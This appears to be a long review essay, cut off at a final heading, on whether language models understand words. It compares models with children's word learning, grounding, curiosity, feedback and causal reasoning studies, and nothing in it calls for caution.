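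The philosopher W. V. Quine described the problem any such learner faces. Someone points towards a rabbit in a field and calls out "Gavagai", which could mean the rabbit, the field or the rabbit's colour. One proposed solution is cross-situational learning, in which the learner tracks what tends to be present when people use a word. If "ball" comes up in the garden, the kitchen and the bath, and a ball is usually in view, the learner can rule out the other meanings. Vong and colleagues' network did something similar with CLIP's method. It learned to match still frames with transcripts of what people were saying at the time, starting from a vision network trained only on Sam's video.

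The researchers tested the model the way psychologists test infants, by asking it to match a word to one of four pictures. On 22 common categories from Sam's world, it chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A version of CLIP trained on 400 million captioned images scored only 66.7 per cent on the same test, partly because some of the frames were ambiguous. The result shows that a network with no built-in knowledge of language can learn the names of some everyday things from a small part of one child's experience.

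The network did not learn "hand". Vong told Science Friday that hands were in view nearly all the time, but people mostly said the word when Sam was playing in sand, so the network connected it with sand. Sam had an advantage because he could move and feel his hands.

Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from three children, including Sam. The best networks scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent on new frames from the same child's video. On photographs of objects against a white background, the same children's networks scored only about 37, 28 and 30 per cent, so much of what they had learned was tied to particular homes. The child whose network scored 43 per cent on her own frames had heard many conversations about things out of view.

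In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. If a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year, that is about seven months of waking life. The best network scored 81.6 per cent on photographs of 60 common objects, but its vision came from a separate network trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. Networks whose vision was learned only from the children's videos scored far lower. The internet-trained vision also did better on frames from those videos, so its advantage did not come only from the test photographs looking like internet pictures.

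Most of what the children heard was of little use for this kind of learning. By an automatic count, only about 10 per cent of utterances referred to something visible in the frame, though human checks suggested nearer 16 per cent. Training on only the utterances the program picked out raised the best score to 88.8 per cent, and training on everything else cut it sharply. A child who can tell when a parent is talking about something in view therefore has a large advantage over a learner that treats all utterances alike.

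Children also improve on a different schedule from the networks. At one year old they recognise few of the test words, even though they have been awake for more hours than all the video lasts. Their vocabulary then grows very fast. The networks started learning from small amounts of data and improved much more gradually. Frank and colleagues suggest that children's growing memory, attention, concepts and social skills might explain the acceleration, and conclude that connecting words with sights is not enough to produce it.

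They also compared the word meanings learned by the best network with adults' judgements of how related pairs of nouns are. The correlation was 0.31. A simple program that used only the words in the same utterances, without pictures, did better, with a correlation of 0.45. The network's results still correlated with people's judgements after the researchers allowed for what the text-only program had learned, so the pictures added information that the words lacked.

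### Words that agents invent together

Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?*, think that adding pictures to text prediction leaves out the most important part of how people learn words, which is using them to communicate. A child who hears "bear gone" as her toy bear disappears guesses what the speaker means. When she later hears "ball gone", she can work out what each word contributes. Children sometimes guess wrong. One Flemish two-year-old, who had heard adults say "goed weekend" (have a good weekend) when leaving his nursery, said it at home whenever he left the room for a few minutes. Children gradually learn from other people's reactions which guesses are right.

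Beuls and Van Eecke describe a simulation of this process with ten software agents that start with no words. In each exchange, two agents face a scene of three to ten geometric objects, and the speaker has to draw the listener's attention to one of them. If the speaker has no suitable word, it makes one up, such as "demoxu". The listener points to the object that fits best, or signals that it does not know the word, and the speaker then points to the right one. Success strengthens the word for both agents and shifts its meaning towards the object, while failure weakens the word.

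An agent stores a meaning as a typical value μ, a spread σ and a weight ω for each of its 20 sensors, which measure things like area and colour. It calculates how well an object with sensor readings x fits the word as

fit = Σ (ω_i / Σ_j ω_j) exp(−|x_i − μ_i| / σ_i).

One agent mostly used the word "demoxu" for small spheres. For that agent, the word came to depend on three measurements of area, one of which had a typical value of 1,344 pixels and a spread of about 77. An object of exactly 1,344 pixels scores 1 on that measurement, and one of 1,421 pixels scores about 0.37. After a million exchanges, the agents had settled on about 50 words each and succeeded in more than 99.5 per cent of exchanges about new scenes.

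In a second simulation, a tutor asked a learner English questions about similar scenes. When the learner could not answer "How many blocks are there?", the tutor told it the answer, and the learner searched for a series of steps that would produce it, such as finding the objects, picking out the cubes and counting them. After a similar question about spheres, it could form the general pattern "How many Xs are there?" After about 25,000 exchanges, it was answering nearly all the questions. The researchers had supplied the steps themselves, including counting, along with concepts such as colour and size, so the learner had to discover only how English expresses them.

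These agents tie their words to sensor readings and keep them because they work, which many critics say language models don't do. But a word can be fully grounded in an agent's sensors and still mean nothing that a person would think of. The method worked equally well when the "objects" were credit-card transactions, each described by 28 numbers. One of the resulting words, "ziseni", meant roughly a low value on the second number, which was itself a statistical mixture of other measurements. The simulated worlds are also tiny, and Beuls and Van Eecke do not expect the approach to match the abilities of large language models soon.

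### Robots that follow instructions

Robots driven by multimodal models can now follow instructions in ordinary language to carry out tasks with several steps, such as opening a cabinet. As in Milano and Nolfi's simulated agent, words in these systems become connected with movement, but the strength of the connection depends heavily on the training. Xie and Alanwar tested a robot-control model in scenes where only the instruction showed which task to do, and it did the right one on 97 per cent of trials. In other scenes, the layout of the objects had always gone with one task during training. When given a different instruction in those scenes, the model never followed it, because it had learned to go by the layout and ignore the words. A second model, π0.5, followed the new instruction on 28 per cent of trials and completed neither task on 42 per cent.

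Training a model on two kinds of data does not ensure that it uses them together. If one kind is enough to predict the right output, nothing in the training forces the model to use the other. Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models text and images that disagreed. A perfect observer would rely more on whichever was clearer. The models adjusted in that direction, but only 11 to 82 per cent as much as they should have, and many of their answers copied the text.

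### Do images remove the objection or enlarge it?

One answer is that images only give the model more patterns to fit. CLIP learns which pictures go with which captions, much as a text-only model learns which words go together. Kadambi and colleagues call multimodal models' understanding "statistical, lacking experiential grounding", and the network that confused hands with sand seems a good example. Searle argued something similar in 1980, when critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms. Some symbols the man in the room received would then come from the camera, and some he handed out would move the arms, but they would all be meaningless shapes to him.

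The other answer is that images remove the objection in its original form. Bender and Koller argued that a learner cannot get from words to the world if its data contain only words. A photograph of a coconut adds a more direct link to the world, because the coconut itself shaped the pattern of light in the picture, whereas people choose which words to put together. Images also allow the learner's mistakes to be checked against something other than text. For example, the video shows that the thing people call a hand is not the sand. And if children learn some of their first nouns by tracking what is in view when people speak, they too are using statistical patterns, yet nobody concludes that they don't know what a ball is.

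The second answer works better as a reply to Bender and Koller, whose argument is about what text lacks. It does not answer someone who thinks that finding patterns can never amount to understanding, however varied the data. That objection isn't specific to text and would apply equally to a network trained on everything a child sees, hears and touches. To hold that the child understands but the network doesn't, the objector has to point to something the child does besides finding patterns. For instance, Sam could reach for a thing, hold it up and see what his parents called it, while the network trained on his video could only process what the camera had recorded.

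## Does it matter that children direct their own learning?

Many psychologists think children learn language so quickly partly because they can influence what they experience next, which the network trained on Sam's video could not do. Other writers put more weight on children having their own aims, or on their being alive. People use "autonomy" for all three ideas, but evidence for one does little to support the others.

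### Three kinds of autonomy

In self-directed learning, the learner chooses what to attend to, try or ask next. *Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a constructivist theory, in which children build their knowledge of language from what they encounter. Caroline Rowland, who led the work, says in Neuroscience News' *Why Children Learn Language Faster Than AI* that children can master language so fast because they explore, putting objects in their mouths, crawling towards new toys and pointing at what interests them. *Active Learning in Language Development* similarly argues that children pick out the linguistic information they want.

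A learner can direct its own learning without having goals of its own. For example, an image-recognition program can select the pictures it classifies with the least confidence for its developers to label, without wanting anything. Toddlers do have goals, but a toddler who says "more" is generally trying to get more juice, not to learn words. *Language learning as ontogenetic adaptation* accordingly treats language learning as a by-product of pursuing many goals with other people.

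In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) rely on the idea that a speaker is a living system that has to keep itself going. As enactivists, they hold that thinking and speaking are things a living body does as part of sustaining its way of life. But a bacterium that swims towards sugar also keeps itself going and can't learn language, so keeping itself going isn't enough to make something a speaker.

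### How children shape what they hear

Babies influence what adults say to them well before they can ask questions. *Who Leads and Who Follows?* describes research in which 12-month-olds pointed more when an adult responded with new information about an object than when the adult just shared their interest. Babies also seem to care who responds. In a 2012 experiment by Katarina Begus and Victoria Southgate, 16-month-olds pointed less at new objects if the adult with them had earlier called familiar things by the wrong names.

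When a child points at an object, adults often name it, and the child is especially likely to learns those names. The naming may cause the learning, or the child may learn the word because the object already interested her. Handling objects also helps, because an infant who lifts a cup to her face sees little else that a new word might mean. Twenty-month-olds learn a name particularly well when a parent says it while the object is in full view. Preschool children also ask what a word means when they notice that they don't know it.

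Rowland, Sander and Zhang (2026) describe studies in which caregivers adapted to what their children were paying attention to, while the children changed how they directed their attention to get the most from the exchange. It is therefore hard to tell from ordinary family life how much of the benefit comes from the child's choices and how much from the parent's good responses to them.

### Learning with and without a choice

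Experimenters can test whether choosing matters by following some of a child's choices and ignoring others. In *Infants Learn What They Want to Learn* (Begus, Gliga and Southgate, 2014), an experimenter held up two unfamiliar objects until a 16-month-old pointed at one. On half the trials, she demonstrated how that object was used, for example by brushing her hair with it. On the other half, she demonstrated the object the infant had not chosen. Ten minutes later, the infants copied 40.6 per cent of the actions they had seen with objects they had chosen, and 12.5 per cent of the others. They had rarely looked away during either kind of demonstration, so inattention does not explain the difference.

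The experimenter might have discouraged the infants by ignoring them. In a second experiment, one group always saw a demonstration of the object they pointed at, while another group saw single objects and had no choice. The infants who chose copied 26.0 per cent of the actions, and the others copied 12.2 per cent. This suggests that choosing helps, but the 34 infants copied few actions in total, 16 in the group that chose and 8 in the other. The difference would not have been significant on the usual two-sided test. The infants were also learning what objects do rather than their names.

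*No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning* (Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether infants learn names better when they choose which object to hear named. Gert Westermann, one of the researchers, also co-wrote "Constructing language". The study showed 75 infants aged 20 to 23 months four unfamiliar objects on a screen. For a third of the infants, looking at an object for 0.7 seconds made the computer name it ("Look, it's a Teebu!"). Another third heard the names in a sequence chosen by one of those infants, and the rest heard them in random order. The computer then asked for an object by name, and an eye tracker measured how much more the infants looked at it after hearing its name. The increase was 8.5 percentage points for infants who had chosen, 9.8 for those who got another infant's sequence and 8.0 for those who got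 a random one. The data were about eight times as likely if choosing made no difference as if it did.

In a tablet game, children even seemed to learn words less well when they chose which objects to hear named. Ackermann, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Word learning from a tablet app*, studied 130 German-speaking children aged two to four. Half of them tapped one of two objects to hear its name. Each of the others watched the choices made by a child of similar age, with the same timing. When the children later had to tap the object that was named, those who had only watched did better. The result was similar with 32 Malay-speaking children, but a measure of where they looked showed no difference between those who chose and those who watched. Making choices may therefore have interfered with the tapping test rather than with learning.

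None of this refutes Rowland. A computer that names whatever an infant looks at is a poor substitute for a parent who responds when the infant points, and some infants may not have realised that they were in control. The infants also triggered the names of 3.5 of the four objects on average, so their choices had little effect on which names they heard. But the experiments count against the simple claim that children learn a word better when they have chosen to hear it.

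These findings also bear on whether we can judge someone's understanding of a word by how she learned it. The infants who had no choice learned the names about as well as those who did, and it would be strange to say that only the infants who chose knew what a teebu was. Choosing what to learn about does not seem necessary for learning a word, at least for a child who has already spent nearly two years exploring.

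### The data gap

Self-directed learning appeals to researchers partly because children learn from so little language. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) estimates that children take in between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, or at most about 30 to 40 million by age three. Developers train language models on trillions of words. According to Neuroscience News, a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years to learn language.

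The figure is even higher for later models. Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen report in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (2025) that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens, a little over half of them ordinary language. At Frank's average of about 560,000 words a month, a child would need roughly a million years to hear that much ordinary language. The comparison is not quite fair, because Llama 3 can do things three-year-olds cannot, such as write software or summarise a contract. Frank therefore compared children with networks trained on about as much speech as a child hears.

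### Children speed up

Frank started from the accumulator, a common model of word learning. Every word has a bucket, and each time the child hears the word, a drop falls in. When the bucket is full, she has learned the word. If the drops are all the same size, each hearing contributes equally. Frank asked whether the drops get bigger as the child gets older.

In his model, each child i has an ability θ_i, which changes with age t, and each word j has a difficulty δ_j. The probability that the child says the word is

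P = exp(θ_i − δ_j) / [1 + exp(θ_i − δ_j)],

and ability grows as

θ_i(t) = ξ_i + κ_i log(t/a₀) + log H,

where ξ_i is the child's basic efficiency, a₀ is a reference age of 18 months and H is the number of waking hours in a month. The important number is the exponent, κ. The odds that the child says the word grow in proportion to t^κ, so a κ of 1 means steady returns and a larger κ means that later experience counts for more.

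If a child has a 10 per cent chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months, her chance at 24 months would be about 13 per cent with an exponent of 1 and about 78 per cent with an exponent of 12.

Frank fitted the model to checklists on which parents had repeatedly marked the words their children said. The checklists covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, in three American English collections, one Norwegian and one Japanese. The exponent was between 10.6 and 13.3 in each collection, and the model estimated an exponent above 1 for 99.5 per cent of children. A version of the model with steady returns fitted badly and implied that children would not learn some of the words until they were 21.

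Older children also need to hear a word far fewer times to learn it. In Frank's example, a toddler hears "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler hears "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeats it the next day.

He then trained small GPT-2 networks on recorded conversations with English-speaking children, including what the children said. The largest training set had 24 million words, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. For about 600 words from the checklists, he tracked how well the networks predicted each word as they got more data, and calculated an exponent from the steepness of the curve. The exponents clustered around 1, both within a single training run and across 180 networks trained on samples of different sizes.

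The networks' average error on these words followed the same pattern. It fitted the formula

L = E + B/D^β,

where D is the number of words in the training data, E is the error that no amount of data would remove, and β was about 0.32. Each doubling of the data therefore removed about 20 per cent of the remaining avoidable error, whether it took the network from 1 million words to 2 million or from 12 million to 24 million. In children, the corresponding share rose as they got older.

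### What might cause the acceleration

Self-direction is only one possible cause of the acceleration, and Frank did not test it. Besides the growing memory that he and his colleagues mentioned in their video study, he points out that children come to recognise words faster, so they get more out of each sentence. They also learn how to learn, so a child who knows "cup" can guess that "whisk" means the other thing on the table. The amount of speech children hear per hour barely changes between 8 and 36 months, so hearing more each day cannot explain the acceleration. Frank thinks changes in how children and their caregivers interact might contribute, and a child who can walk, point and ask does interact differently. But his data cannot separate the effect of those changes from the effect of a better memory.

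A large exponent also doesn't prove that a child's learning accelerates. Suppose she starts saying a word after about 55 equally useful experiences of it, which come at random times. Her chance of saying the word would still rise from low to high over a few months, about as steeply as with an exponent of 12. A parent's checklist records whether a child says a word, which can change abruptly even if her knowledge has grown gradually. The networks' exponent comes from how well they predict a word, which has no such threshold. Frank reanalysed the children's data with the formula he had used for the networks and still found a large gap, but he was measuring different things in the children and the networks. The falling number of exposures is better evidence that children speed up.

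The results also don't describe modern chatbots, which can often use a new word correctly after a single definition in the prompt. Frank replies that this ability usually appears only after a model has trained on far more data than a child ever gets.

### Feedback as language teaching

Children also learn from how people respond to what they say. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues think this feedback matters a great deal, and that explicit correction is only a small part of it. When a parent nods, or asks what the child meant, the child finds out whether she was understood. The researchers cite a 2024 experiment with artificial languages in which people needed feedback to learn complicated patterns, like the choice between "Mary gave the book to John" and "Mary gave John the book". Linguists influenced by Chomsky have mostly thought that feedback matters little, because they think children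 rely mainly on an inborn capacity for grammar.

They regard reinforcement learning from human feedback as an idealised version of this. They tested its effects on two OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation: davinci, which had only been pretrained, and text-davinci-003, which had also been trained with feedback. The models had to continue phrases such as "The dog with the cats" with "is" or "are". People often get this wrong because the plural "cats" comes just before the verb.

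Across nine types of sentence, the correlation between davinci's accuracy and people's was −0.04. For text-davinci-003, which had feedback training, it was 0.86. This model was more like people because it was worse at grammar. On sentences like the one about the dog with the cats, its accuracy was 0.28, compared with 0.97 for davinci.

With only nine sentence types, the true correlation for text-davinci-003 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.97. The two models also differed in more than feedback, since OpenAI built text-davinci-003 from a later base model that it had also trained on computer code. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest that human raters may have unknowingly favoured answers containing humanlike errors, and they doubt that feedback causes these errors in people. So the model may have come to make these errors for a reason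 unrelated to why people make them.

More childlike feedback has not yet produced a better learner. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) comes from a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child hears while growing up. The researchers trained a small model on dialogue, then rewarded its replies in ways inspired by child development. On a grammar test where guessing scores about 50 per cent, the best version scored 56.36 and the competition's baseline model scored 72.16. The rewarded models were better than the baseline at keeping track of things described in a text, where the best scored 36.03 against the baseline's 28.06, but they did worse on almost everything else. The dialogue model was already behind the baseline before the rewards, so the poor scores reflect its original training as much as the feedback.

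### A robot with curiosity

One way to test whether self-direction speeds up learning is to build it into a machine and measure the difference. Tinker, Doya and Tani did this in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), using a simulated robot with two wheels, an arm, a low-resolution camera and touch sensors. Each command to the robot combined one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five shapes, such as "push left green cone". The robot trained on only 60 of the 180 possible commands.

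On each attempt, the robot had two objects around it and 30 steps to carry out the command. Whenever it achieved any of the possible goals, a tutor said what it had just done, even if the command had been for something else.

The researchers used ideas from active inference, a theory on which an agent acts partly to improve its own predictions. The robot learned to choose actions that scored well on

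D_KL(q‖p) + r + entropy,

where r is the reward for carrying out the command and the entropy term encourages varied movement. The first term is the robot's curiosity. It measures how far an observation moves the robot from its earlier beliefs, p, to its new ones, q. As a simplified example, suppose the robot thinks an object is equally likely to be a pole or a pillar, and touching it makes the robot 95 per cent sure that it is a pole. The curiosity term is then about 0.49. If the robot had already been 94 per cent sure, the term would be only about 0.001, so it would gain almost nothing by touching the object.

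After 60,000 rounds of training, the curious robot carried out 85.1 per cent of the commands it had never trained on, compared with 41 per cent without the curiosity term. The best version was curious about the tutor's voice as well as sights and touches, which gave it an incentive to do things that would make the tutor say something informative. This is a little like a baby pointing at something to hear its name.

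However, curiosity mainly shortened training, since the robot without it reached 80.8 per cent after twice as much. Halving the training is useful, but small compared with the gap between a child's tens of millions of words and a model's trillions. Tinker and colleagues also warn that their robot lacked most of what helps a child learn, including months of experience before the first words and adults who follow the child's attention.

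### Having something at stake

Enactivists would not expect a curiosity term to make a robot a speaker. Birhane and McGann argue that claims about the linguistic abilities of language models rest on two mistaken assumptions: that a language is a complete thing which a model could capture, and that data can contain all of it. They think of language as an activity, and borrow much of their account from Ezequiel Di Paolo and his colleagues.

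On this account, speaking has three features that language models lack. People speak with their whole bodies, using gesture, tone and timing as well as words. They take part in exchanges that they shape together and that none of them fully controls. Their situation is also precarious, whereas a model has nothing at stake in what it produces. A living body dies if it stops feeding and repairing itself, and a person can lose a friend or a job when a conversation goes wrong.

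Birhane and McGann illustrate this with algospeak, the coded vocabulary people invent to stop social media platforms from hiding or removing their posts. Someone who wants to talk about suicide may write "unalive". People coin such words because they badly need to say something that the platform might suppress if they said it plainly. A model trained on their posts can learn to use "unalive" correctly without ever having had that need.

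This describes a real difference between people and models, which would remain even if a model learned as fast as a child. Whether it is a difference in understanding is less clear. A nurse who warns a patient about a dangerous drug and a bored clerk who reads out the same warning have very different stakes in it, yet both understand it. An enactivist can answer that the clerk also has a body that poison could harm, and that this is how she knows what "dangerous" means. Like the argument that understanding needs senses, this answer is persuasive for "dangerous" but much less so for "seven". Birhane and McGann conclude that models are not linguistic agents in the way humans are, which leaves room for some other kind of understanding.

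### What models now choose for themselves

Language models that work as agents now decide for themselves what to do next. Shanahan (2024) points out in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that a model in the strict sense does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot. Any autonomy therefore belongs to the whole system, including its tools and stored notes.

Such a system can direct some of its own learning. If it comes across an unfamiliar term, it can look the term up, read the results and search again. But searching does not usually change the model's parameters, so what it learns lasts only as long as the text stays in its context or its notes. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does change the parameters. Because the model trains on its own attempts, it influences what it learns from, but developers choose the tasks and decide what counts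 as success. A child in a playroom has more freedom, because she can pick up a toy without anyone setting her a task.

It is harder to say whether these systems have goals of their own. Their aims come from training and from users' instructions, but that doesn't rule it out, since children don't choose to be hungry or curious either. Those drives come from evolution. A better test may be whether a goal lasts from one situation to another and guides behaviour when nobody has asked for anything. A two-year-old who wants the red cup, for example, will still want it after her father has changed the subject. A chatbot waiting for a message is not pursuing anything. An agent that spends hours on a piece of software sets many smaller goals along the way, but it has them because of the task, and it normally stops when the task is done.

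No current model has to keep itself alive. Operators can shut a model down for a year and restart it unchanged. A robot that recharges its own battery comes slightly closer, but people have to build and repair its body, whereas a child's body grows and heals by itself.

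## Must a speaker be able to check words against the world?

Someone who is told that the soup is hot can taste it to check, and if it is cold, she may also learn something about the person who told her. A text-only model cannot do this during pretraining, which rewards it for predicting "The soup is hot" whether or not the soup is hot. Some researchers conclude that such a model does not understand the sentence, because it cannot check what people say against the world.

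### Predicting what your own actions will do

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, base this conclusion on active inference, the theory that Tinker and colleagues used to make their robot curious. On their view, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will register next. When a prediction fails, a creature can respond by "changing one's mind to fit the world" or by changing the world to fit the prediction (*Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a textbook on the theory). For example, someone who expects milk in the fridge and sees none can stop believing it is there, while someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can put on a jumper to make the expectation true.

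For this to work, the brain has to predict what the creature's own actions will do. It needs to estimate

P(next sensation | sensations so far, action),

whereas a language model in pretraining estimates

P(next token | tokens so far).

A living creature and a language model both learn from errors in their predictions. But the creature chooses its actions, so it can test a doubtful prediction, while the language model's errors measure only how its prediction differed from what somebody wrote. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that genuine understanding requires testing a model by intervening in the world.

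Clark (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, uses his cat to illustrate the difference between correlation and causation. He usually sees his furniture when he sees the cat, but neither causes the other to appear. When he treads on the cat's tail, he causes the wailing and scratching that follow, and a creature that acts has to know this difference. Clark grants that text gives models real information about the world, because people write about looks, tastes and sounds, and about actions and their results. He calls this a "verbal fossil trail" of what people have done, and compares the model to someone who has records of all previous experiments but cannot run any.

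That comparison does not obviously support his conclusion. Someone with such a library would know a great deal, and nobody would say she failed to understand the records. She would be stuck only when she wanted to know the result of something no one had tried. Clark answers that people understand sentences about scratching cats because they have spent their lives poking and prodding things. This is a claim about how understanding develops, so the best evidence would come from creatures that could perceive the world but not act on it.

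Active inference is also contested as a general theory of the mind. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that the theory has not explained how a creature works out which of the many things it knows are relevant to what it is doing. But the argument about action can be right even if the rest of the theory is wrong.

### Two kittens in a carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel for three hours a day and kept them in the dark the rest of the time. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements pulled the other along, so both saw much the same things but only the walking kitten caused the changes in what it saw. The experimenters then placed the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass surface with a shallow drop under one side and a deep one under the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had ridden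 showed no sign of doing so.

*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a later experiment that makes it unlikely that the riders had simply become timid. Each kitten had one eye uncovered while it walked and the other while it rode. It passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other. Held's team found something similar in people who wore prisms that shifted their view to one side. The wearers learned to correct for the shift when they walked around, but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair, or even when they controlled the wheelchair themselves.

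Other researchers had trouble reproducing the kitten result. One team suspected that the riders had been bored, so it let kittens that could not walk watch toy racing cars. These kittens did learn to tell the deep side from the shallow one. Researchers also disagree about what the riders lacked. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* points out that they may have seen depth perfectly well but not yet learned to connect what they saw with how to move.

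Bermejo and colleagues distinguish three senses in which action can matter to learning. It may merely help, it may be causally necessary, or it may be part of what the learning consists in. Pezzulo and colleagues need action to be at least causally necessary, but the experiment with kittens and toy cars suggests that walking only helps. Those kittens could still turn their heads and follow whichever car they liked, so they were not completely passive. The experiment cannot settle the question about models, because no kitten has been as passive as a language model in pretraining, and seeing depth is very different from knowing what "deep" means.

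### Seeing and doing

Judea Pearl gave the same worry a mathematical form when he charged, in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), that machine learning is curve fitting. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he separates three levels of question, which he labels seeing, doing and imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives an everyday example of each: what a symptom tells us about a disease, whether an aspirin will cure my headache, and what would have happened if I had acted differently.

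Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Its doctors gave a drug mainly to the severe cases.

| | Given the drug | Of whom recovered | Not given the drug | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered less often, with P(recovery | drug) = 0.58 and P(recovery | no drug) = 0.70. A program guessing who recovered should therefore assign a lower probability of recovery to those who took it. But someone deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs to know what would happen if everyone took it, which Pearl writes as P(recovery | do(drug)). If doctors chose whom to treat based on severity alone, this is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. If nobody took the drug, it would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55.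 So the drug helps, even though the overall correlation makes it look harmful.

A statistician can work this out without an experiment, but only because she knows that severity came first and influenced the doctors, which the numbers don't show. Suppose instead that the doctors had given out the drug at random, and that "severe" and "mild" described each patient's blood pressure an hour later. Every number in the table could be the same, yet the drug would now be harmful because it would have raised most patients' blood pressure, and 58 and 70 per cent would be the right figures to compare. Pearl concluded that a system which only optimises some property of its data, without reference to the world outside them, cannot get beyond the first level, however sophisticated it is. According to *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, by his co-author Mackenzie (2023), Pearl believed in 2018 that computers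 could not correctly answer questions about interventions, let alone about what might have been.

### Learning from other people's experiments

Hospital records of this kind show only which things occurred together. Text also contains reports of experiments, such as "In a randomised trial, 70 per cent of patients given the drug recovered, compared with 55 per cent of the rest." A model that learns to predict those figures has learned only a conditional probability, the chance that some words follow others. It still gives the right answer to a question about the effect of giving the drug, because the people who ran the trial intervened by assigning the drug at random. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, observe that the data in a scientific paper don't become merely observational when someone reads the paper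 instead of writing it.

Early results fitted this reply. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023) found that methods built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outperformed earlier algorithms on causal tasks. According to the blog post *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, Pearl has since agreed that language models can learn from the causal models in what people write, but he describes their output as a "salad of rumors" and denies that this amounts to learning about causes from data.

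Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a learner could pick up the method of experimenting by watching, because some researchers thought a model could only recite known results. They built small artificial worlds with five quantities, A to E, which affected one another differently in each world. In one world, for instance, raising A might raise C, which might lower E. An expert program first changed each quantity in turn to see what happened to the others, then took the best action for raising a chosen one. They trained a network only to predict the expert's actions.

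During training, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, D was the best way to raise E, and the network had to carry out the experiments itself. It discovered the new connection and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whatever action had produced the highest value. In a version with ten quantities, the network received a cue identifying the five that mattered. It then ran the right experiments on combinations it had never trained on.

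The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. They described scenes in which one undisclosed property (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward. The model could alter an object so that it stood out in one respect, then learn whether picking it up earned the reward. In the prompt's four worked examples, the answer was always one of the same two properties. Chinchilla could then identify the third property when it was the correct answer, provided that the examples included explanations or reasoning.

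So a learner can acquire a strategy for testing things before it has tested anything, which weakens the claim that a model has to be formed through action. The network still had to act to find out something new, and in a follow-up it failed at test time when it could only watch. The demonstrations were also unusually good, since the expert always ran the right experiments, and the worlds contained only a few variables and no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect that active training will generally produce more robust strategies.

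### The ruler and the teapot

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), three psychologists asked whether models could come up with things that people had not already written down. In one problem, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can use a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. People usually associate a ruler with a compass, but only the teapot would work, because you can trace round it. The researchers also asked which object goes best with a compass, and the correct answer to that question is the ruler. They tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five models, and gave the models each question with the options in all six orders.

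| | Chose the object that goes with the usual tool | Chose the object that would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Guessing would score about 33 per cent, but text-davinci-003 scored only 8.9 per cent, so something must have biased it towards the wrong objects. The association between rulers and compasses is a plausible cause.

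A second line of research used a blicket detector, a machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes one block is enough and sometimes it takes two. The machine and the word are both invented, so nobody can rely on what they have heard about them. Four-year-olds who were free to play with a virtual version worked out which blocks were blickets and used them to turn on the machine. The researchers then described the children's experiments to ChatGPT, PaLM and LaMDA, which did not find the correct rule.

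Yiu and colleagues concluded that machines may need more than language and images to innovate as a small child does. The blicket result does not quite support this, because the models had the same data that the children had produced by acting. The models failed to reason correctly from that data, and a learner that could act on the world could have made the same mistake.

These results are out of date. GPT-4, released only a few months after text-davinci-003, was already within ten points of the children on the harder task. Some models have since proved open conjectures, so they can produce more than what people have told them, at least in mathematics. The original problems would be a poor test of current models, because the published papers are likely to be in their training data. Yiu and colleagues already faced this difficulty in 2023, when some models cited the researchers' own earlier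 articles as the source of their answers.

### Passing things on and finding things out

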